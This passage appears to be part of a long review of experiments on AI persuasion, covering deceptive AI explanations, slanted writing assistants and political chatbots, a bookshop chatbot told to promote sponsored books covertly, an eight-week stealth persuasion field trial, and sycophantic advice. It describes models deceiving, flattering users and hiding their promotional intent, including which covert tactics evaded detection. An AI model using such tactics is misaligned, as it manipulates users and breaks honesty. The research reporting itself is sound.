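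Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. They also suggest that Claude did well because it expressed more conviction. The 2026 debating experiments did not support that explanation, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did and still won.

People may not be able to learn to distrust a bad adviser without help. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, participants followed an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, no less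 often than the always-right one.

Jones and colleagues didn't find much advantage for the truth either, and only when people were already confident in their own answer. This matters for everyday advice, because people tend to ask about things they are unsure of, and they may wait years to learn whether advice about a pension or a career was sound. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, unlike in the political experiments.

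An AI's explanations can make a false claim more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,192 Americans judged whether 20 news headlines or trivia statements were true, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were deceptive, and some participants also received a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more than a false verdict alone did, and they were more persuasive than honest explanations. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected. Explanations were less convincing when they did not logically support the verdict.

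The trivia results need some caution because an example in the paper has its labels reversed. It labels "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. If the experiment contained the same mistake, at least one "deceptive" explanation persuaded people because it was right. The main results do not depend on that example. The researchers also selected GPT-3's best explanations, so the experiment shows what a careful deceiver could do with the model, not what it would produce unaided.

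Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), as summarised by Liu and colleagues, found that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories on subjects from the moon landings to vaccines. A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), examined why. Of the changes the researchers made to the conversations, only removing the facts weakened the effect. People who had changed their minds overwhelmingly credited the AI's tailored facts, evidence and logic, while far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness.

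In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told models to argue for or against it. The models' usual safeguards were in place, but the prompt allowed them to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the AI argue for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than did people who heard the AI argue against it, and reported more trust in AI.

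The truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguing for one. The AI's arguments against a conspiracy also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while its arguments for one had little effect on them. False beliefs may therefore be easier to create than to spread, though people may write differently for friends than for researchers. An experimenter can also guarantee that a correction reaches the people who need it, which a public health agency can't do.

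### How far the results carry into ordinary life

Paid volunteers and students earning course credit may give an AI more attention than it would often get elsewhere. In the 2025 political experiments, people could leave after two exchanges without losing their basic fee, yet the conversations averaged seven exchanges. That suggests real interest, but among people who had already agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained written discussion is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

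The researchers also chose the topics. Someone who has never thought much about a farm subsidy can shift their opinion by 20 points without giving up a belief that matters to them. The problem is worse with invented products, because people have no experience, brand loyalty or friend's opinion to weigh against the AI's claims. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window, so they could not look anything up, whereas a real investor could search for the fund's name.

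The experiments may also understate the AI's influence. Participants used the chatbot only once, while many people consult the same one every day, and Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose health conditions might make the study distressing.

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting change of 1.9 points is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. It is also small, so the long-term influence of such conversations probably depends on how often people have them.

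The donations in the policy experiments illustrate that people can change their opinion without acting on it, but the AI in those experiments was arguing about a policy, not asking for money. Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to get participants to donate from their £1 bonuses to the charity Save the Children. The average gift was 21 pence higher than after a control conversation. With professional fundraisers, it was about 7 pence higher. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

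Most of these measures do not distinguish being persuaded by a good argument from being tricked, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. The quiz experiments can at least identify people who ended up with a wrong answer, and Sabour and colleagues can identify those who chose a harmful option. In experiments on politics and investment, researchers could compare a model that hides its goal with one that states its goal openly and argues just as hard.

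## Experiments in which the slant is hidden in ordinary help

Stealth persuasion is persuasion slipped into help that the user sought for another purpose. Most people use chatbots for things like finishing a letter, looking something up or choosing a present, rather than arguing about immigration, and the help they get can carry an opinion or an advertisement they did not ask for. In experiments, the effects range from very large to barely measurable, depending mainly on whether the user was already dealing with the subject on which the AI was slanted.

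### Writing assistants that finish the sentence

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that, like predictive text in an email program, suggested text in grey whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions word by word. The assistant ran on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to explain why social media is good for society or, for another group, why it is bad.

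The assistant that favoured social media roughly doubled the odds that a sentence in the post praised it, and the assistant that opposed social media doubled the odds that a sentence criticised it. Laziness explains only part of this effect. The fastest writers were influenced most, but those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still clearly favoured the assistant's side. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

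The participants' opinions also shifted, though less than their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The effect size was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the hostile one. Few people noticed the slant: 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who probably disagreed found its suggestions unbalanced.

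This is only probable because the researchers did not measure people's opinions before the task. They asked people afterwards to recall their earlier opinions, and even these recollections leaned slightly towards the assistant's side.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked at how this happens by giving 19 people a similar task, then replaying each session on screen and asking what the writer had been thinking. Suggestions tended to arrive before the writers had worked out what to say. The writers then stopped searching for points of their own and started checking whether they agreed with the suggested one. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". Another found the suggestions so distracting that he typed fast to keep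 them from appearing.

Participants felt in control because they could reject or delete anything. But people who check whether they agree with each sentence will catch a false or offensive claim and still miss a one-sided selection of points, as in the bypass example.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even in the text they typed themselves. This may be partly because writing about a topic led to more suggestions on it, since the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun.

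Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two more experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that one experiment tested whether the assistant changed opinions only by supplying new arguments. Some participants wrote about standardised testing in schools with an assistant that favoured it, while others read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing unaided. The assistant moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

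Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose not to accept anything, so they may differ from the rest. That difference probably makes the shift look smaller, though, because in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text.

The other experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, which the 2023 experiment had not done. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted towards its side, while those of unaided writers did not change.

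The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on all these experiments, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The article likens the warning to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Writers who get such a general warning know to be careful, but they still don't know what they would have thought of without the assistant.

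It is still unclear why writing with the assistant changes people's minds. Dolan reports three possible explanations from Williams-Ceci: people may adjust their stated opinion to fit what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or have the assistant's points most in mind. The last explanation best fits the people who accepted none of the suggestions, although someone who rejects a suggestion may still write about its subject. The experiments also don't establish how long the change lasts.

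### Political information and a city budget

Many people use a chatbot like a search engine. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans look up little-known political topics, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. The researchers gave them a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them. About four in five opened by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

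Participants got a slant anyway, and it shifted their opinions. Among both Democrats and Republicans, the conservative version lowered support for policies that liberals usually favour, and the liberal version lowered support for policies that conservatives favour. The liberal version did not raise support for liberal policies any more than the neutral version did, apparently because the neutral version had already raised it in both parties. A model that declines to take sides can therefore still shift opinion in one direction.

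In another task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They drafted a budget, asked the chatbot for feedback and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative version of the chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasized different themes, which for the conservative version included citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices.

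Fisher and colleagues found that 54% of the people given a slanted version recognised that it was biased, but found no sign that it influenced them less than those who did not. This is weaker evidence than the failure of warnings in the writing experiments, because the sample was small and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed the bias. People who said they knew more about AI than most were swayed less in some of the comparisons, but this finding is only tentative and needs further study.

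### Choosing a book with a chatbot that has something to sell

In the writing and politics experiments, people mostly reported opinions, but Salvi and colleagues observed a choice with a small real consequence. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, which they expected to receive. The computer had randomly chosen a fifth of the books they saw and marked them as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

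Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ reliably between models.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in readers keeping their book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
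| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Promoting chatbot, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Promoting chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no reliable difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to promote sponsored books did. The instruction rarely led the models to state outright falsehoods about those books, so most of the influence came from slant rather than deception. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, and nearly all used glowing language.

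How the model described the rival books may have mattered more than how it praised the sponsored ones. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The models chose their own tactics, so these are only correlations. If they reflect cause and effect, a reader who watches for gushing recommendations would miss the more effective tactic.

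The labels made little difference to what readers chose. In the labelled version, the researchers warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books and marked each of those books "Sponsored". The share of readers choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than without labels, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so this was not a single randomised comparison. Labels may therefore help somewhat, but readers who saw them still chose sponsored books about twice as often as readers whose chatbot only listed those books first.

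One reason may be that the models used almost the same sales tactics with and without labels. They sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A reader could know that a book was sponsored without realising that the chatbot had also played down the alternatives.

When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the models tailored their praise to the reader less often and described the other books more fully. This reduced their sales of sponsored books by about a third, but they still sold far more of them than the chatbot that only listed those books first. Readers were also about half as good at spotting the promotion.

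The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly promoting chatbot reported any bias, but they identified the books it favoured with an average accuracy of 80%.

Salvi and colleagues then offered each reader a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between versions, and the researchers conclude that the persuasion had really convinced people. But many participants may not have cared much which book they got, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40. Shoppers spending their own money might be harder to persuade.

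Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three versions with a promoting chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The drop occurred even in the version with labels, so people had evidently learned much less from the labels than from the researchers. If people are manipulated when they no longer endorse a decision after learning how the advice came about, most of these readers were not manipulated, but a substantial minority were.

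### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a cause

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people would write, ask or shop for. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) let users choose what to discuss. The team built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, participants simply got used to the new chatbot, and their trust in it rose slightly.

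In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For 1,422 people, hidden instructions made the chatbot argue against their position on universal basic income, which is regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The chatbot was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the talk had already turned to something like jobs, taxes or automation. The other 1,738 used the chatbot without these instructions. The researchers also assigned 632 of these people to a single conversation in the final survey, in which a chatbot would openly try to change their mind. Of those 632, 514 answered the survey.

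The researchers chose basic income to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans hold firm views on the topic, and everyday questions about money provide openings for it. The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

Even so, basic income came up much less than expected. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of the chatbot's daily news digest and added suggested questions about the economy to its home page. They made both changes for every group to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned at least once, and 44% had had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

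| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in an imagined vote on $1,500 a month (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Increase in feeling that the AI was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
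| Increase in feeling that the AI was biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The stealth effect is statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test, but its interval just reaches zero, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to one about twice as large as the estimate. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no change or build-up.

People in the stealth group were a little more suspicious of the chatbot than users of the unmodified version, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were 0.12 to 0.14 points on five-point scales. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried this could lose customers. They may be right, but the stealth group trusted the chatbot about as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. The researchers asked about bias only at the end, so it is unclear when people became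 suspicious.

Hiding the persuasion did not reduce the suspicion it aroused relative to how far it shifted attitudes. With both methods, people's sense that the AI was trying to persuade them rose roughly four times as much as their attitudes shifted, measured in standard deviations. The hidden campaign aroused little suspicion largely because it involved so little persuasion.

### Why the bookshop and the field experiment differ

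The hidden instruction to promote raised the share of readers choosing a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points, compared with a chatbot that only listed those books first. In the imagined vote on basic income, hidden instructions made a difference of about 1 point. An average effect has two parts:

average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

In the bookshop, the promoting chatbot reached everyone, because every reader had come to choose a book. In the field experiment, the instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people reached, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the effect, but it would still have been only about a fifth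 as large as the effect of the open conversation.

So the shortage of openings is only part of the explanation. The chatbot's remarks were also weak. In a typical conversation where basic income came up, the chatbot's sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and the user was thinking about something else.

Timing also exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, whereas some of the stealth group had last heard about basic income weeks before. In the large British experiments on political persuasion, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation faded at that rate, it would drop to about 0.14, or four times the stealth effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey to measure the fading but cancelled it because the first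 stealth effect was so small.

An earlier test on the same platform helps to separate the effect of secrecy from that of brevity. For about a week in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health, without revealing its aim, or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, about five times the effect of the basic-income campaign. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was no longer detectable. A hidden slant can change people's minds when they have asked about the subject and the chatbot can answer at length.

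Everyone who asks a chatbot what to buy is in that position. The shopper raises the choice, the chatbot describes all the options, and the decision follows within minutes, before the effect can fade. Shoppers also don't usually have a settled opinion for the chatbot to overcome, whereas the chatbot in the field experiment argued against each person's existing view. The writing-assistant experiments were similar to shopping in that people were already composing an argument on the subject when the suggestions appeared. The half-point shift in the experiment on standardised testing is about as large as the shift from the open conversation about basic income, although the questions and the people were different.

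### How much reassurance the field experiment gives

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, and that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. Their experiment is the best evidence so far on stealth persuasion in something close to everyday use. It supports their conclusion well for a chatbot that covertly promotes a cause in unrelated conversations, but less well for chatbots slanted in other ways.

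By the researchers' classification, each participant had about 18 conversations during the eight weeks that could have led to basic income, and in the stealth group the chatbot raised the subject in only 11% of them. The researchers may have counted too many conversations as opportunities, but the low exposure seems to reflect the chatbot's cautious instructions as much as a lack of opportunities. A bolder company could have had its chatbot raise the subject several times as often, but this would also have aroused more suspicion, as Grok did when it brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations.

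A company could also slant only its AI's answers to political questions. Velez and colleagues reply that such questions are rare. They cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation for about 0.01%. But a topic that makes up a small share of conversations can still come up for many people. On the researchers' own platform, only 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterm elections, yet that was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people. Some participants no doubt had many of them and others none.

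Politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75% of the Claude conversations. Slanting all of those answers would resemble the social-media test more than the basic-income campaign. Velez and colleagues expect outside auditors to notice a slant spread over so many topics, and they expect that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to have firmer opinions. Both are plausible, but their experiment did not test either.

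The experiment tested only one issue, basic income, and the effect would probably be smaller on other political questions. Basic income has had supporters in both parties, and most voters are harder to move on abortion or on a presidential candidate. But the experiment may also understate what a company could do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train its model to be more persuasive or feed it slanted sources. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have put them on their guard.

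Over the eight weeks, people in the stealth group averaged only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its side, and nearly half of those who ever saw basic income mentioned first saw it in the last three weeks. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument did hear it more often, but they didn't change their minds any more than the others. However, they averaged only 1.9 such conversations, compared with 0.8 for the others, so the comparison cannot show what dozens of these conversations over several years would do.

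Small effects can still add up across many users. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. If a slanted chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point among its users, two million voters would have to use it to produce that change. A popular product might have that many in a large state, and Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close race. But the 1-point estimate is compatible with zero, and it comes from a hypothetical vote on an issue that most people have hardly thought about.

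If a million of a shop's customers behaved like the readers in the experiment, the promoting chatbot would lead about 390,000 more of them to a sponsored book than the search page would.

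## Whether AI advice makes people's opinions more alike

Suppose a brother and sister disagree about whether their mother should move into a care home, and each asks a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot will tell both of them that they have good reasons, which may push them further apart, but giving them much the same facts and considerations may bring them closer together. Chatbots do both at once, so experiments are needed to find out which effect is stronger.

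### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how readily 11 models took the user's side. Given 2,000 Reddit posts describing a conflict in which other users had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time on average. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. That comparison counts only replies that explicitly took a side, which made up fewer than a third of a typical model's replies.

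The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were larger, at 2 points and 1.5 points, among 804 people who only read an imagined conflict and one AI reply. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

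If both people in a quarrel consulted a sycophantic chatbot, each might become more certain and less willing to give way. Cheng and colleagues could not test this because they recruited only one side of each conflict. They also had no group that thought about the conflict without AI, so they could not tell whether the sycophantic chatbot hardened people's views or the other chatbot softened them.

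### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the missing comparison. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, most of which affected their pay. For example, they chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger, decided how to invest some money, and worked out the tax a person with a given income would owe. In one unpaid task, they rated a policy that would raise household incomes but cause 10% inflation.

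For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending a lot or sending little. The researchers then randomly chose whether they would decide straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one with instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and the conversations lasted about three minutes. The researchers measured how far apart the two sides ended up:

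gap = average choice of people leaning towards more − average choice of people leaning towards less

They measured choices in standard deviations and pooled the tasks.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's points that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Change among people leaning towards more | – | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change among people leaning towards less | – | +0.10 | +0.02 |
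| Gap between the two sides, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, yet it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. It widened at a similar level of significance in one task, which asked participants how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

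The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about where it was without AI. Sycophancy therefore pushes people apart, but with the ordinary chatbot something else outweighed that effect. This fits the results on quarrels, where Cheng and colleagues also compared a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one and found a difference in the same direction.

The averages of two groups can move closer together while the choices within each group spread out, so a smaller gap between the averages does not mean that everyone chose more alike.

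### What the experts predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. When told about the experiment, 85% expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. They were also asked how the conversations would change the gap if the chatbot was sycophantic, neutral or the opposite of sycophantic. For the sycophantic case, 82.3% predicted a wider gap.

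The 82.3% is therefore a forecast about a chatbot that the experts had to assume was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that raising the subject first may have made the experts' errors larger. Many of the predicted effects were also small. The 110 experts who also forecast individual tasks expected the gap to widen by 0.08 standard deviations on average. It narrowed by 0.13 on the measure they had to predict, which handled the three yes-or-no tasks differently.

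The most likely reason for the narrowing is that the chatbot gave people useful information. In tasks with a right answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The two sides also converged more when the AI stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing points, though these two patterns are only correlations.

People may also learn to discount flattery, as someone whose friend praises everything learns to hear lukewarm praise as criticism. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence at best, because frequent users may differ from others in other ways.

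People may want some validation from a chatbot without wanting ever more of it, which could explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict. In the experiments on quarrels, people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that didn't validate them, and rated its replies 9% higher in quality. In the decision tasks, people found a chatbot that was more sycophantic than usual slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the tasks' opening messages to 102 other models and found no rise in sycophancy since 2024.

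Their result may not extend to decisions that involve people's identity or relationships, since estimating a stranger's tax bill involves neither. On politics, Conlon and Schwardmann cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) on four polarised issues. Standard models did not affect attitudes, but models deliberately made sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did.

### Similar wording and similar opinions

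Most of the research on whether AI makes people more alike concerns their writing, which researchers can collect and compare without asking anyone what they believe. But people whose writing has become more alike may still hold different opinions. Two residents, for example, can send the council letters with the same polite opening, three-paragraph structure and closing appeal, one in favour of a bypass and one against it.

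*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) summarises two early experiments in which AI help made people's writing more alike. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote with a preference-trained model produced less varied content as a group, which they attributed to the text the model contributed. Doshi and Hauser found that readers judged stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but that these stories also resembled one another more.

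In these results, content and story ideas became more alike, not only polite phrases. Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions stop writers from looking for points of their own, which may be one reason. But people can come up with similar story ideas without sharing convictions, and someone may use a suggested argument in an essay without believing it.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews the wider research and treats language, perspective and reasoning separately. Its evidence on language includes studies of real writing, which found that stylistic variety declined on Reddit and in scientific papers as people took up language models. It also cites research in which AI-written college application essays resembled those of affluent applicants. The declines may have other causes, such as changes in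 who posts on a site or in a journal's rules.

Much of Sourati and colleagues' evidence on perspectives concerns the models. Models tend to reproduce the mainstream views of Western, educated populations, and when asked to speak for a particular group, they often capture its average view but miss its internal disagreements. Sourati and colleagues argue that repeated use passes this narrowness on to people. That is plausible, but evidence about models does not establish that their users' views have narrowed.

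### How alike the models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that different companies' models are too similar for people to escape a shared slant by using different chatbots. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers scored how close the lists were, with identical answers scoring 1.

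When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models shared whole phrases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Most of the answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group used weaving.

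Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and found the similarity scores hard to interpret. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so a score of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks beside the score of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8.

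Some of the effect remained. In the original study, 61% of pairs of a model's answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity, even at a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The river metaphor appeared in 80% of a new set of time metaphors from 15 models and in 90% of the original researchers' answers from 43 models. The weaving cluster did not hold up, since only 3% of those original answers used it. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

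Neither study has a human comparison. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, so a crowd of human writers might do it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not settle whether the hivemind is real.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem of scoring similarity by asking models for single words and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. When asked simply to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

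Parikh also compared the models' answers with those of American students, whom earlier researchers had asked to list examples in 20 categories. Parikh used the first example each student gave. On average, the most common answer in a category accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students began with oak. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where two-thirds of the students named the United States and the models almost never did.

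The two procedures differ because the students knew they could go on to list more examples, and students from around 2004 are a narrow sample of people. Neither point is likely to explain a gap as wide as the one for oak. The larger limitation is that naming a tree expresses no opinion, so a model that always answers "oak" might still give a balanced account of forestry policy.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested a task closer to judgement, choosing which sentences in a document matter most. They compared 18 models' choices with passages that readers of 120 web documents had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model picked 14. Two readers shared about 4 of their choices, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared nearly 9. Much of that overlap arises because readers and models all favour sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths.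 After allowing for this, the two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, and the two models shared 2.8 more.

That pair of models agreed unusually closely. The median pair of models agreed about 2.3 times as much as two readers did, and the smallest models agreed no more than readers did. The comparison also inflates the models' agreement relative to the readers', because the researchers took each model's top choices but drew at random from everything a reader had highlighted. When they treated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 like the readers, the gap halved. The models were also told to rank sentences by importance, while the readers had no task.

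This kind of agreement could affect people's opinions. If a million people ask chatbots to summarize the same government report, the summaries may all emphasize the same passages and omit the same others. Even if every summary were accurate, there would be less variety in emphasis than if each person had read the report themselves.

### What a second chatbot adds

Suppose two chatbots each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time, because both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in only 4%. If they always make the same mistakes, an answer they agree on is still right only 80% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the figure is 86%. A user who sees two chatbots agree can't tell how correlated their errors are.

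Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants gets three samples from nearly the same distribution. This is a fair description for one-word answers. Even the exceptions were predictable: when models asked to name a condiment didn't answer ketchup, they answered mustard 91% of the time. Spiro found that models' forecasting errors were highly correlated, which suggests a similar pattern in a more consequential task.

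Training methods that companies share seem to be part of the cause. Parikh tested several openly published models at successive stages of their development. The models moved most towards the common answers when developers trained them on examples of good replies. But even before any chat training, the models ranked the common answer above its main rivals in 56% to 68% of categories, so the similarity begins in the text they all learn from.

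Switching to another company's model can still help on some questions, though users can't tell which ones from the company's name. Grok took noticeably more conservative positions on migration than the other models in the Swedish writing test, so a user who compared it with ChatGPT would have seen a difference. In Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit every time, while most models said cheddar and apple.

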